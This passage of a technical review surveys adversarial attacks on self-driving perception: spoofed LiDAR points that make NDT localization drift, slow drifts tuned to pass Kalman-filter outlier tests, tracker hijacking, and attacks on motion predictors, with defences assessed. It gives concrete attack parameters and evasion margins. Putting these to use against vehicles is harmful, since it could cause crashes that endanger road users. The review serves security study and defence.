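The researchers also hid regions on a real road and recorded the scene with a 16-beam LiDAR. With one region hidden, GeoTransformer's position error for one pair of scans rose from 0.13 to 5.95 metres, and the estimate implied that the vehicle had hardly moved. This result should not be taken as typical, because the researchers had searched for a vulnerable pair of scans. The networks had also been trained on 64-beam scans, and HRegNet already performed poorly on the new data before the attack.

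According to the paper, driving platforms don't yet use such networks for localization. Autoware uses NDT, which compares the whole scan with a map instead of selecting a few matches. When the researchers deleted six regions from its 128-beam scans at a crossroads, the pose was wrong by 0.28 metres and 1.8 degrees. At a second position, the errors were 0.5 metres and 2.9 degrees. The position errors are small compared with those in the other studies, but a 2.9-degree error misplaces an object 50 metres away by about 2.5 metres on the map.

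Between those two positions, the car drove some distance without registration, which may have made the second error larger. After the car left the altered area, satellite positioning gradually corrected the estimate.

Retraining restored much of the lost accuracy. After retraining on 1,000 scans with hidden regions, HRegNet and D3Feat registered nearly as many pairs correctly as before the attack. GeoTransformer achieved most of its improvement with only 200 such scans. The tests used the same kind of attack as the training, so they don't show how well the networks would perform if an attacker added false points.

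### A wall that slides along the map

NDT ignores a false wall in the middle of an empty road. In *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper on localization in Autoware, Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) traced this to the fact that NDT compares each new point only with nearby occupied map cells. A point with no such cell nearby does not affect the result.

False points affect localization if they start where the map already has a wall or a pole. Tanaka and colleagues simulated a copy of a mapped structure that slid slowly along its original line. The copy matched the map perfectly at first, and as it moved, NDT shifted the estimated pose to keep it matched. NDT starts each search from the previous pose, so the next search began slightly off, and the false structure stayed close enough to its map cells to match. The real structures gradually moved too far from their own cells to match.

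The error can persist even after the false points disappear. Once the pose is several metres off, points from the real walls no longer lie near their own map cells, so NDT can't correct the pose.

The attack needed very few points. Before matching, the software merged all the points in each 3-metre cube into one, which left about 300 to 600 points per scan. The false structure made up 72 of 592 points between tall buildings, but only 5 of 305 on a rural road with a cottage. In a more built-up version of one rural scene, the attack was difficult until a parked truck hid a real building, and the error then reached 8.8 metres.

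Autoware rejects a pose if the scan fits the map too poorly. This safeguard stopped the drift, but only after errors of 8.7 to 23.9 metres. As in the narrowing corridor, a good fit was weak evidence that the position was correct.

### Why a Kalman filter can follow a slow drift

Researchers rarely test attacks against a complete set of sensors. In *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or localization and found that only four had been tested against sensor fusion. They expect fusion to correct brief faults much better than sustained ones.

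Most driving systems combine position data with a Kalman filter. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, describe how it works. The filter keeps an estimate of the car's position, velocity and orientation, together with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It repeats two steps. In the prediction step, it uses the measured acceleration and rate of turn to carry the last estimate forward, and the uncertainty grows. In the update step, it corrects the prediction x with a position measurement z from LiDAR or satellites. For a single coordinate, the correction is

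new estimate = x + K (z − x), with K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the measurement. The less certain the prediction, the more the filter trusts the measurement. A common outlier test discards the measurement if

(z − x)² / (P + R) > 3.84

Suppose the prediction and the measurement each have a standard error of 5 centimetres. The Kalman gain K is then 0.5, and the filter discards any measurement more than 14 centimetres from the prediction, so a sudden jump of 1 metre in the measurement has no effect.

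Now let the false position drift by 1 centimetre per scan while the car stands still. The estimate lags behind, but the gap settles at

drift per scan / K = 1 cm / 0.5 = 2 cm

This is far below the 14-centimetre limit, so the filter accepts every measurement and follows the drift for as long as it lasts. In this example, any drift of less than 7 centimetres per scan would pass, which is 70 centimetres per second at ten scans per second.

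An inertial sensor alone can hardly reveal such a drift, because it measures changes in motion rather than position. Its small errors accumulate, and Fukunaga and Sugawara cite a total error of about 2 metres after 30 seconds for a highly accurate unit. A false drift of 10 centimetres per second adds up to 3 metres in the same time.

Tanaka and colleagues used that same speed, with the car stopped at a traffic light in four simulated scenes. Autoware's Kalman filter combined the NDT pose with inertial and speed data. The table shows the largest position error, averaged over five runs.

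| Scene | False points | NDT alone | With inertial and speed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall buildings | 72 of 592 | 9.0 m | 7.0 m |
| One- and two-storey buildings | 28 of 306 | 23.9 m | 7.1 m |
| Rural road with a cottage | 5 of 305 | 13.4 m | 12.3 m |
| Rural road with two poles | 6 of 297 | 8.7 m | 8.7 m |

The filter reduced the largest error by 70 percent but made almost no difference in the last scene. Tanaka and colleagues do not explain this variation. The remaining error was mostly in the forward or backward direction. They note that a filter can limit sideways drift by using the fact that cars don't slide sideways in normal driving.

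The simulated inertial and speed data were accurate, and the speed data showed a stationary car, yet the estimated position moved at least 7 metres. A simple rule that freezes the position when the wheels aren't turning would have stopped this particular attack. A drift of 10 centimetres per second is much harder to notice in a car driving at 36 kilometres per hour, because it changes the speed by only 1 percent.

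The largest errors also take longer to build up than most cars wait at a red light. At 10 centimetres per second, an error of 7 metres takes more than a minute, and the error of 23.9 metres takes about four minutes.

Outlier tests can even reject data from the correct sensor. Shen and colleagues fed false satellite positions into the localization system of Baidu's Apollo, which also received correct positions from LiDAR five times a second. They searched for the most harmful inputs in 10-second windows of a recorded drive. In 76 percent of the windows, the error stayed below 0.9 metres, the distance a car needs to leave a local road. In 14 percent, it exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially, because the filter's position estimate had moved so far that the filter rejected the correct LiDAR positions as outliers.

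This happened mainly when the filter or the LiDAR localization was already uncertain. The reverse case, with false LiDAR positions and correct satellite positions, could be at least as serious in a system that receives LiDAR positions more often. Autoware recovered in the *DisorientLiDAR* test, but the hidden regions caused an error of only half a metre, so the test doesn't settle the question.

### From a wrong position to a wrong turn

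Tanaka and colleagues also drove the simulated car through an intersection between tall buildings, where traffic keeps to the left. An error of 4.9 metres made the software place the car too far ahead. The car began a right turn too early and entered the opposite lane at 8 to 10 kilometres per hour.

Before a left turn, a localization error of 6.4 metres sent the car onto the pavement. Its obstacle detection, which uses the LiDAR scan directly, then recognised a guardrail and plants, and the car stopped. Detection limited the damage only because something solid was in the way, and there was nothing for it to detect in the opposite lane.

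In both cases, the car also failed to stop at a traffic light because its estimated position was already past the stop line. Autoware looked up the line's location on its map, so the position error affected which traffic rules the car followed as well as where it drove.

### Switching to inertial sensors

Instead of blending LiDAR and inertial data continuously, a system can compare them and stop using the LiDAR pose when the two disagree. The group behind *D-SLAMSpoof* built such a defence, called ISD-SLAM. It calculates the car's motion twice, once from SLAM and once by dead reckoning, which adds up measured movements without looking at the surroundings. It then computes

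D = w₁ × (difference in direction) + w₂ × (difference in speed)

with weights w₁ and w₂ chosen in advance by simulation. If D exceeds a threshold, the system discards the SLAM pose and continues with dead reckoning. When the attack ends, it restarts SLAM from a clean state and joins the new path to the old one. To bridge the gap, it assumes that the car kept a constant velocity.

In two simulated test sequences, the system detected 97 percent of the attacked cases, and 96 percent of its alarms were correct. The group had tuned the weights on a different course. Switching to dead reckoning also prevented the sharp rise in position error that the moving false wall otherwise caused in FAST-LIO2.

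The share of alarms that are correct would probably be much lower in normal traffic, because the test sequences contained many attacks. Almost every scan on real roads is genuine, so even a low rate of false alarms could produce more false alarms than correct ones. The group also says that choosing the weights remains difficult when the route is unknown.

The group tested the defence against false walls that cause abrupt errors in speed and direction, but not against the slow drift that Tanaka and colleagues used. In a moving car, that drift changes the speed so little that a threshold low enough to detect it would probably also react to ordinary sensor errors.

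Dead reckoning is also only a short-term substitute. If its error grows with the square of time, as it does when the measured acceleration is slightly off, a car that is off by 2 metres after 30 seconds would already be off by 29 centimetres after about 11 seconds, enough to reach the lane line on a local road. Wheel sensors can extend this time because they measure speed directly, but a car that can no longer rely on its LiDAR pose still has to slow down or find another source of position fairly soon.

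Inertial sensors don't depend on the LiDAR scan, so false points can't affect them directly. However, Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe experiments in which sound or electromagnetic signals produced false readings of acceleration and rotation. Such interference has to come from close by, and its effect depends heavily on how the sensor is mounted and shielded. To defeat ISD-SLAM this way, an attacker would have to make the false inertial motion agree with the false LiDAR motion.

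## Does tracking over time absorb false detections or prolong them?

Tracking absorbs most detection errors that last only a scan or two, but it can prolong an error when a false detection matches an existing track. In the clearest demonstration, which used camera images, attacking three frames was nearly always enough to pull a track away from its vehicle. There is less evidence for LiDAR, mostly from case studies and tests of individual trackers.

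### From detections to tracks

Most driving software uses tracking by detection. For every object it keeps a position and a velocity, usually in a Kalman filter like the one used for localization. With each new scan, it goes through four steps:

1. Predict where each tracked object should be now, from its last position and velocity.
2. Match the predictions with the new detections. A pair can match only if the two boxes overlap enough or lie within a set distance of each other.
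3. Use each matched detection to correct the track's position and velocity.
4. Start a new track once an object has appeared in several consecutive scans, and delete a track once it has gone unmatched for too long.

Tracking filters out brief errors. Suppose a detector reports a false car in one spot in a random 10 percent of scans. If a new track needs three detections in a row, any three consecutive scans have a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating one. A real car that the detector occasionally misses keeps its track, because the software estimates its position from its last known motion until the detector finds it again.

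The limits in step 4 vary widely. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, cite a recommended setting of 6 frames to start a track and 60 to delete one, for a camera with 30 frames per second. Damanaki, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying 3D Perception via Least-Squares Graphs for Multi-Agent Object Tracking*, used 3 LiDAR scans to start a track and 2 to delete one.

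A long deletion limit helps a tracker keep real objects through missed detections, but it also makes false tracks last longer. Suppose an attack makes a false car appear in a random half of all scans. A tracker that needs three detections in a row to confirm a track will do so after 14 scans on average, or 1.4 seconds at ten scans per second. If it deletes the track after two missed scans in a row, the track lasts another six scans on average. If the limit is ten, the track lasts more than three minutes on average, provided the attack continues. Zhang, Luo and colleagues make the general point that tracking can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one.

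### How a track stores an error

Step 3 explains how a single false detection can have a lasting effect. Let r be the difference between the detected and the predicted position, and Δt the time between scans. A simple filter computes

new position = predicted position + α r

new velocity = old velocity + (β / Δt) r

With ten scans per second, a position gain α of 0.5 and a velocity gain β of 0.2, one accepted detection that is 0.5 metres off moves the track by 0.25 metres and adds 0.2 / 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 metre per second to its velocity. If the object then goes undetected for a second, the track ends up 1.25 metres off.

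If correct detections return immediately, the damage is small. After three of them, the position is off by less than 5 centimetres, though the velocity error is 0.3 metres per second in the opposite direction from before. To make the error last, an attacker has to suppress the correct detections or push the track so far away that they no longer match it.

The attacker can also keep supplying false detections. In the same filter, detections that accelerate steadily at a metres per second squared settle at a distance of

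a Δt² / β = 0.05 a

from the predictions. At 3 metres per second squared, the gap never exceeds 16 centimetres. After two seconds, the false detections have still moved 6 metres and reached 6 metres per second. A distance limit wide enough for ordinary traffic would accept all of them, just as the localization filter accepted a slow drift.

Random errors can also harm a track if they are large and occur in every scan. In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added noise to the input of EagerMOT, a tracker that combines LiDAR and camera detections. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in the LiDAR detections clearly degraded tracking, while noise of 100 pixels in the camera detections hardly affected it. In the filter above, 0.5 metres of noise would typically make the velocity estimate wrong by 1.2 metres per second, a serious error for any system that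 uses it to forecast motion.

### Three camera frames

The 2019 "tracker hijacking" attack by Jia and colleagues removes the target's true box from the camera detector's output in each attacked frame. In the first attacked frame, it also adds a similar box, shifted in a direction the attacker chooses but still close enough to match the track. This gives the track a false velocity, so when the attack stops, the true box returns too far from the track's predicted position to match.

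With the recommended limits, the hijacked track can continue for two seconds. Meanwhile, the tracker takes 0.2 seconds to start a new track for the real vehicle.

Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 suitable clips selected from 100 random ones in a public driving dataset. In ten, the attack moved the track of a parked vehicle into the car's path, and in the other ten it moved the track of a vehicle ahead out of the car's path. The attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average. A single frame was enough in 30 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the filter's noise setting, and three frames were almost always enough.

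An attack that only erased the true box had to work in 60 frames in a row, the full deletion limit, to be certain of deleting a track. Jia and colleagues say this requires a success rate above 98 percent per frame. Attacks that lasted for fewer frames succeeded in at most about 25 percent of cases.

"Success" here meant that the returning box matched no existing track, so it didn't measure whether a car would have crashed or braked. The two outcomes also differ in severity. A car following at 25 metres per second travels 5 metres during the 0.2 seconds that the vehicle ahead is untracked, whereas a false vehicle in its path for two seconds could easily trigger hard braking. All the tests were digital, and the tracker matched boxes only by their overlap in the image.

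### LiDAR counterparts

LiDAR research has largely overlooked this attack. Zhang, Luo and colleagues sort sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles into 34 kinds. Only one targets object tracking, and it works through cameras.

The closest LiDAR experiment, in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021), injected points instead of shifting them. The false points lay in the same direction as a real vehicle but at a different distance, which is hard to detect with a single camera. The tracker received five detections per second and rejected those that were too far from its prediction. The limit was loose enough to accept 99 percent of genuine detections.

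In the first of two cases, a real vehicle was stopped at an intersection 35 metres away. Over two seconds, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues added ten clusters of false points that seemed to accelerate towards the car. The detector recognised eight of them and the tracker accepted all eight, producing a track that implied a collision in just over one second.

The second case began with an established track of a vehicle that was keeping a constant distance ahead on a highway. Five clusters in one second gave the track a false velocity away from the car. An adaptive cruise control relying on this track would speed up towards the real vehicle.

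Each case comes from a single scene. The detector also made the attack easier because it outputs only one object for each vehicle the camera sees, so the false detection replaced the true one. An ordinary LiDAR detector could output both, and the real vehicle might then keep its track. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues themselves write that isolated errors do not persist in a car that tracks objects over time.

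Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who can alter the LiDAR's data stream inside the car, and they plan the false objects' motion around the tracker. A false object first stays 15 metres away for 2.5 seconds so that a track can form. It then approaches to 1 metre over 4.5 seconds, with steadily growing acceleration. By the end it is closing at 9 metres per second, yet in the example filter its detections would stay within roughly 20 centimetres of the predictions. The smooth approach therefore keeps the object within the distance limit, and the attacker doesn't need to know the tracker's settings.

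Ordinary point shifts give a more reassuring result. Damanaki and colleagues used PGD to attack the SECOND detector on V2V4Real, a dataset recorded by two cars driving near each other. They then fed the detections to AB3DMOT, a standard Kalman-filter tracker. For one of the cars, the scores were:

| Largest shift per point | Detection mAP | sAMOTA | Objects tracked for over 80% of their time |
|---|---|---|---|
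| None | 48.8 | 49.7 | 39.9% |
| 20 cm | 9.2 | 33.7 | 12.9% |
| 25 cm | 1.6 | 19.1 | 5.9% |

(sAMOTA is a rescaled AMOTA.) At 20 centimetres, the detector kept 19 percent of its clean score and the tracker kept 68 percent. But the share of objects tracked for most of their time fell by two thirds, so the tracker was still losing many objects for long periods.

Some of the difference may come from the scoring. The tracking scores require an overlap of only 0.25, so they count displaced boxes that a stricter detection score would reject. The attack was also designed to raise the detector's loss in each scan separately, not to displace a box in the same direction across scans. A filter is best at averaging out such uncoordinated errors. A shift attack meant to give tracks a false velocity would be a harder test.

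### Trackers that follow a single object

A single-object tracker receives one starting box, and a neural network finds the same object in each later scan, usually by searching near its last estimated position. It has no separate detector, no competing detections to match, and no rules for creating or deleting tracks. A wrong box can therefore send the next search to the wrong place, with no independent detection to correct it.

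*Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR Point Cloud Tracking Against Adversarial Attack* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four such trackers. P2B predicts the object's centre from each of several points on the object, then chooses the candidate box with the highest confidence. BAT also uses the distances from each point to the box's centre and eight corners. STNet converts its features into an overhead map and looks for a peak. M2-Track separates the object's points from the background in two consecutive scans and estimates how the object moved between them.

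Each design needs its own attack loss, which here the attacker minimises:

- For P2B and BAT, the loss is low when candidates far from the true position have high confidence and nearby ones have low confidence.
- For STNet, it is low when the peak moves to the opposite side of the map.
- For M2-Track, it is the difference between the estimated motion and a false target, the true motion plus the object's own width, length and height. Hitting this target would leave no overlap between the estimated and true boxes.

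The table shows the Success score, which summarises box overlap, for cars on KITTI.

| Attack | P2B | BAT | STNet | M2-Track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 63.3 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Random directions | 51.5 | 58.7 | 65.2 | 66.0 |
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 51.8 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 54.0 |
| C&W (seeks small shifts) | 37.8 | 56.1 | 65.2 | 57.0 |
| PGD | 20.4 | 43.1 | 21.4 | 6.6 |
| TAN | 34.5 | 37.7 | 53.6 | 38.4 |
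| TAPG | 41.6 | 53.3 | 61.5 | 53.6 |

PGD did by far the most damage to STNet and M2-Track, but it also moved points much further than most of the other attacks. Tian and colleagues measured the shifts on P2B and found that the most displaced point was about 63 centimetres from the nearest original point with PGD and 9 centimetres with FGSM. The PGD results are therefore weak evidence of how shifts of a few centimetres would affect the trackers.

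Those PGD shifts also lowered BAT's score to 37.0, below the 43.1 from attacking BAT directly. The same thing happened with detectors and segmentation networks, so the direct attack doesn't measure the worst case here either.

TAPG (target-aware perturbation generation) is Tian and colleagues' own black-box method. It calculates shifts on P2B and applies them to the other trackers in four steps:

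1. Run P2B to find the object's box.
2. Add a little random noise to the points inside the box and leave the background alone.
3. Split the shifts at random into two parts, and lower the attack loss for each part separately as well as for both together. A penalty on the Chamfer distance keeps the cloud close to the original.
4. Repeat with a new random split until the total stops falling.

The random split is meant to keep the attack from depending on one exact combination of shifts that fools only P2B. On KITTI cars, TAPG reduced Success by 16 percent for BAT, 9 percent for STNet and 21 percent for M2-Track. The P2B result is not black-box, because TAPG uses P2B's gradients. For M2-Track, nearly all the effect came from concentrating the attack on the object's points, since removing the random split raised the tracker's score only from 53.6 to 54.1.

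TAN, an earlier method that trains a network to produce the shifts, did more damage to all four. But Tian and colleagues observed that it tends to move the whole object. A tracker that accurately follows displaced points will report a displaced box, so part of the damage isn't due to a fault in the tracker. The same problem arises in registration when an attack moves an entire scan.

On nuScenes, most attacks had much less effect on cars. TAPG lowered STNet's Success from 40.6 to 39.6, while shifts in random directions lowered it to 39.1. Tian and colleagues suggest that training on the sparser nuScenes scans makes trackers tolerate small shifts. Under PGD, STNet's score for cars fell by only 4 percent, which fits this explanation, but its score for pedestrians fell by 63 percent. M2-Track's score for cars also fell from 57.2 to 12.5, so sparse data doesn't always protect trackers.

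The attack altered every scan after the first, so these scores don't show which errors were new and which the tracker carried forward. Testing persistence would require attacking only a few scans and measuring how long the tracker takes to find the object again.

### Checking new points against earlier scans

*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) looks for objects that were absent from earlier scans. It compares the points of each new scan with those of the previous ten, without relying on a detector's boxes. It estimates how every point moved between scans and shifts the old points to their expected current positions. The estimate penalises different motions within one cluster, so that false points can't easily split a real object. The method then merges old and new points, groups them into clusters and discards every cluster that contains an old point. Any remaining cluster has no match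 in the earlier scans and may be false.

On nuScenes, ADoPT recognised 97 percent of scans with a false car, 98 percent with a false cyclist and 95 percent with a false pedestrian when each object had up to 200 points, and it raised false alarms in 4.5 percent of clean scans. An earlier method that compares motion with detected boxes found 98 to 99 percent of false cars but only 48 to 57 percent of false pedestrians, with false alarms in about 20 percent of scans. For sparse false cars of at most 64 points, ADoPT recognised 85 percent, with false alarms in 9.3 percent of clean scans.

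These false-alarm rates are high for continuous driving. At ten scans per second, 4.5 percent means a false alarm about every two seconds. Cho and colleagues also chose separate clustering settings for dense and sparse attacks, based on the resulting detection and false-alarm rates. A car that doesn't know which attack to expect would therefore probably do worse.

The full version of the check took 2.1 seconds, long enough for many trackers to create and use a false track. A faster version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87 percent of the original accuracy.

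ADoPT covers only false objects that appear in a single scan. Cho and colleagues suggest that deleting the false points immediately would also stop longer attacks, because the object could never build a history. That works only while the check catches the false points. It missed 15 percent of sparse false cars, and false points that enter the stored scans help make the next ones look genuine.

The tests did not include removal attacks, and the method as described would miss them because it discards any cluster that contains only old points. It would also usually miss shifts of a few centimetres. The clustering joins points up to 25 centimetres apart in the dense setting and 75 in the sparse one, so a slightly displaced point normally stays in a cluster with old points.

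Most of ADoPT's failures involved false objects that touched real ones. Cho and colleagues consider these mostly harmless, because the car has to avoid the real object anyway. But for tracking, this could be the most important gap in the defence, because hijacking starts with a false detection close to a real vehicle and then changes that vehicle's apparent velocity.

### Sharing detections between vehicles

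The method of Damanaki and colleagues, ARLOT, instead uses a second car's view. The two cars exchange their detected boxes, convert them to common coordinates and match those that overlap. ARLOT then connects all N boxes in a graph and adjusts their centres. Let x be the detected positions along one axis, and let c contain the other car's position for each matched box that needs correcting and the original position for the rest. The new positions u minimise

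‖Lu − Lx‖² + ‖u − c‖²

The matrix L adds up each box's differences from all the others. The first term therefore preserves the boxes' relative positions, and the second pulls matched boxes towards the other car's estimate. A Kalman-filter tracker uses the resulting positions. If a track has no match, the tracker tries again with a second set of positions, calculated with the two cars' roles reversed.

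The table gives sAMOTA for ARLOT and two existing ways of sharing detections.

| Method | No attack | One car, 20 cm | One car, 25 cm | Both cars, 20 cm | Both cars, 25 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked car alone | 49.7 | 33.7 | 19.1 | 33.7 | 19.1 |
| V2V4Real method | 80.9 | 74.7 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 40.1 |
| DMSTrack | 84.4 | 75.7 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 42.2 |
| ARLOT | 83.5 | 76.4 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 46.1 |

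Most of the benefit comes from having a second car. Sharing raises the score by more than 30 points even without an attack, and all three methods keep much of that advantage when only one car is under attack. The graph adds at most 4 points over DMSTrack. The paper's headline improvement of 23.3 percent is a relative gain in AMOTA, from 11.9 to 14.7, over the weaker of the two existing methods, while the stronger one scored 14.0.

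The graph adds little, probably because the first term of the equation heavily penalises moving one box alone, which changes its differences from all the others, but stays at zero when all the boxes move together. If the graph contains ten boxes and one car has placed a single shared object 1 metre off, the solution moves all ten boxes by about 10 centimetres, and the wrong one by only 1 centimetre more. The graph could correct an offset common to all of one car's boxes, but it hardly repairs an individual displaced box and slightly disturbs the correct ones.

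Sharing also requires another equipped car that sees the same objects. Both cars must know their relative pose accurately, since even a small heading error misplaces distant objects. Damanaki and colleagues altered the scans but assumed that both cars share their actual detections. A car that sends invented boxes could create false tracks in its neighbour without an attack on the neighbour's LiDAR.

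## How do altered scans become wrong motion predictions?

Motion prediction magnifies position errors because the software estimates velocity from positions recorded a fraction of a second apart, then uses that velocity to predict motion several seconds ahead. In simulated attacks, a dozen false points near a parked car often made the software predict that the car would pull out, and the planner then braked, accelerated or changed lanes.

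### How a small error grows

Suppose a predictor receives another car's position every 0.5 seconds, and each position is off by at most 10 centimetres. The simplest forecast uses the newest position x₀ and the one before it, x₋₁, and assumes that the car keeps covering the same distance every half second. Three seconds is six such steps, so the forecast is

x₀ + 6 (x₀ − x₋₁) = 7x₀ − 6x₋₁

If x₀ is 10 centimetres too far forward and x₋₁ is 10 centimetres too far back, the forecast is off by

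7 × 10 cm + 6 × 10 cm = 1.3 m

A straight line fitted to the last five positions is steadier. The usual least-squares fit gives the forecast

1.8x₀ + 1.0x₋₁ + 0.2x₋₂ − 0.6x₋₃ − 1.4x₋₄

Ignoring the signs, these weights add up to 5, so the largest possible error is 0.5 metres.

The signed weights in each formula add up to 1, so an attack that moves all the positions 10 centimetres in the same direction moves the forecast by only 10 centimetres. Larger forecast errors come from differences between the errors in successive positions. Independent random errors do less harm than coordinated ones. If they are typically 5 centimetres, the first formula's forecast is typically off by 46 centimetres and the second's by 13.

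The fitted line gives a steadier forecast but responds more slowly to real changes in speed. For a car accelerating at a constant 1 metre per second squared, the fitted line is 7.75 metres off after three seconds, compared with 5.25 metres for the two-position forecast.

Heading errors grow too. Coordinated shifts of 10 centimetres can make the rear of a car appear to turn by about 7 degrees. If the predictor projects the car along that heading at 10 metres per second, the forecast is 3.7 metres too far to the side, about the width of a lane, after three seconds. A tracker can add to these errors because its filter stores a false velocity and passes it on.

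### What learned predictors do differently

Most current predictors are neural networks, which learn from recorded traffic how much each past position matters. Many also use headings, nearby road users or a map. Two widely used predictors were most sensitive to the newest position, although a network could in principle learn to ignore an implausible jump there.

*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu et al., 2024) tested the predictors Trajectron++ and AgentFormer. Each network received five past states of a parked vehicle, and the attack altered one of them. Without an attack, the average distance between the vehicle's predicted path and the self-driving car's planned path was 6.3 metres. For AgentFormer, altering the oldest state reduced this distance to 5.9 metres, while altering the newest reduced it to 3.9 metres.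 For Trajectron++, altering the newest state reduced it to 2.7 metres.

Lou and colleagues give different reasons why the two networks are sensitive to errors in the latest state. Trajectron++ reads the states in order and relies most on the latest one. AgentFormer first converts all positions to coordinates centred on the latest position, so an error in that position displaces the whole history.

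### Altering the trajectory directly

An attacker can also mislead a predictor without altering the LiDAR data. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker drives a car along a slightly unusual path. The self-driving car measures this path correctly but predicts motion incorrectly from it.

One attack used PGD to shift each past position in recorded trajectories by at most 1 metre, a limit chosen so that a car in the middle of its lane would stay in the lane. Speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration also had to stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. The attack raised the average displacement error by 167 percent and the error at the end of the forecast by 150 percent, averaged over ten combinations of predictor and dataset.

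The table shows the average displacement error in metres for three predictors on Apolloscape, a dataset of city traffic, and NGSIM, which covers highways.

| Predictor | Apolloscape, clean | Apolloscape, attacked | NGSIM, clean | NGSIM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | 1.97 | 7.14 | 7.29 | 9.24 |
| FQA | 2.37 | 5.64 | 5.44 | 7.05 |
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 | 7.11 | 2.31 | 9.64 |

Trajectron++ made the best forecasts on clean data, but FQA made the best ones under attack. Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain that FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes to earlier ones have little effect. Trajectron++ uses the whole trajectory, so an attacker has more positions to exploit.

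Even with a much smaller limit of 20 centimetres on the shifts, the average displacement error on Apolloscape rose by 86 percent, and the forecasts deviated by an average of 1.3 to 1.4 metres in the direction the attacker wanted. If a forecast simply continued the motion between the last two observed positions, shifting each of them by up to 20 centimetres would cause an average error of at most 1.6 metres over the same six forecast positions. The networks therefore amplified small errors almost as strongly as this crude method can.

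Giving Trajectron++ a map made its forecasts on nuScenes more accurate but didn't reduce the error the attack added. The map lowered the average error from 5.31 to 2.69 metres on clean data and from 8.73 to 6.81 metres under attack, so the attack added 4.1 metres with the map and 3.4 metres without it. These results don't support the study's conclusion that the map makes the model less sensitive to altered positions.

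An attacker needs little knowledge of the network, since a black-box search that only observed the forecasts did about as much damage as PGD, which uses the network's gradients. Such a search is easy because an Apolloscape trajectory has only six past positions, or 12 coordinates, whereas an attack on a full LiDAR scan may have to choose 210,000 coordinates. Sustaining the attack is harder because a single path has to distort every forecast made along the way. When the attack had to work for three seconds, the increase in average error on Apolloscape fell from 239 to 142 percent.

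Smoothing all trajectories after training lowered the error under attack by 13 percent but raised the normal error by 28 percent, the same trade-off as fitting a line to five positions. Smoothing only the trajectories with unusually uneven acceleration lowered the error under attack by 12 percent and raised the normal error by only 6 percent. However, the test for uneven acceleration also flagged 27 percent of normal trajectories.

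*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) later made the attacker's path more realistic by building a model of vehicle dynamics into the search, and still raised prediction error by more than 50 percent. In simulation, the false forecasts made a self-driving car leave the road or hit other vehicles.

### From false points to a false forecast

An attacker who alters the scans has to get the detector to produce the false positions and the tracker to accept them, but those positions don't have to form a path that a real car could drive. Lou and colleagues followed an attack from the altered scans through detection and tracking to motion prediction.

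In one attack scenario, a self-driving car approaches a vehicle parked beside its lane. Ordinary objects near the parked vehicle add small clusters of points to the scan. The detector still finds the vehicle but gets its position or heading wrong, and the predictor then predicts that the parked vehicle is about to move into the car's path.

To learn what errors were possible, the researchers tried 500 arrangements of added points in each of 100 nuScenes scenes and in one scene they recorded themselves. Most position errors were below 1 metre along each axis. The heading errors formed separate groups, including one in which the vehicle appeared to face backwards.

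Testing every arrangement at every possible speed of the approaching car would take too long, so the search works backwards from the forecast. It targets the moment when the car reaches a chosen point on the road, because the predictor relies most on the newest state. The vehicle's appearance from that point doesn't depend on how fast the car got there, although the earlier states do. In outline, the search has two stages:

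1. Find an error δ in the newest state that brings the predicted path close to the car's planned path.
2. Look for an arrangement of points that makes the detector produce roughly that error.

The first stage uses PGD to minimise the average, over a range of speeds, of

‖F(X + δ) − P‖ + distance from δ to the nearest error observed in the trials

where X is the vehicle's recent states, F is the predictor and P is the car's planned path. The second term keeps the search close to errors that the detector can actually make.

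The test system combined the detector PIXOR, which uses a top-down view of the scene, with CenterPoint's tracker, the motion predictor Trajectron++ and a planner that repeatedly optimises the car's path. The attack added three clusters of four points each and could query the system up to 2,000 times per scene. In 63 percent of cases, the predicted path then crossed the car's original planned path. Lou and colleagues call this the collision rate, but it doesn't count crashes, because the planner changes the car's path in response to the prediction. The new plans differed from the original ones by 2.2 metres on average.

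With only 100 queries, the paths crossed in 40 percent of cases. Even so, more than half of the 400 plans changed by over 2 metres lengthwise or 1 metre sideways, which the researchers classified as sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change. When they designed the attack on Trajectron++ but used it against AgentFormer, the paths crossed in at most 31 percent of cases.

Another test of the attack used a real car. A test vehicle with a 32-beam LiDAR recorded scans while passing a parked car at 5 or 10 kilometres per hour, and the software processed the recordings afterwards. A trial counted as successful if the plan changed by more than 1 metre on average. The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, while randomly placed objects succeeded in none of 10. Because the software wasn't driving, the experiment measured changes in the plan and not in the car's motion.

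The attack was less reliable when conditions differed from the attacker's plan. It succeeded in only 5 of 10 trials when the car drove 1 metre further to the left or right, and in 1 of 5 trials when the objects were 30 centimetres out of place. The road trials were run at little more than walking or jogging pace, so the only evidence for normal city speeds comes from recorded nuScenes scenes.

CenterPoint's tracker probably helped the attacker, because it links each detection to the nearest matching object without smoothing its position. A Kalman filter would pass on only part of a sudden shift. The attack's effect is brief, because the false state loses most of its influence once the car has passed the chosen point and newer states follow. A car that braked may therefore soon drive on normally.

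### Checking whether a vehicle could have moved that way

A parked vehicle can't turn around between two scans. Lou and colleagues used this fact to build a defence that compares each change in heading with the largest one a real vehicle could make:

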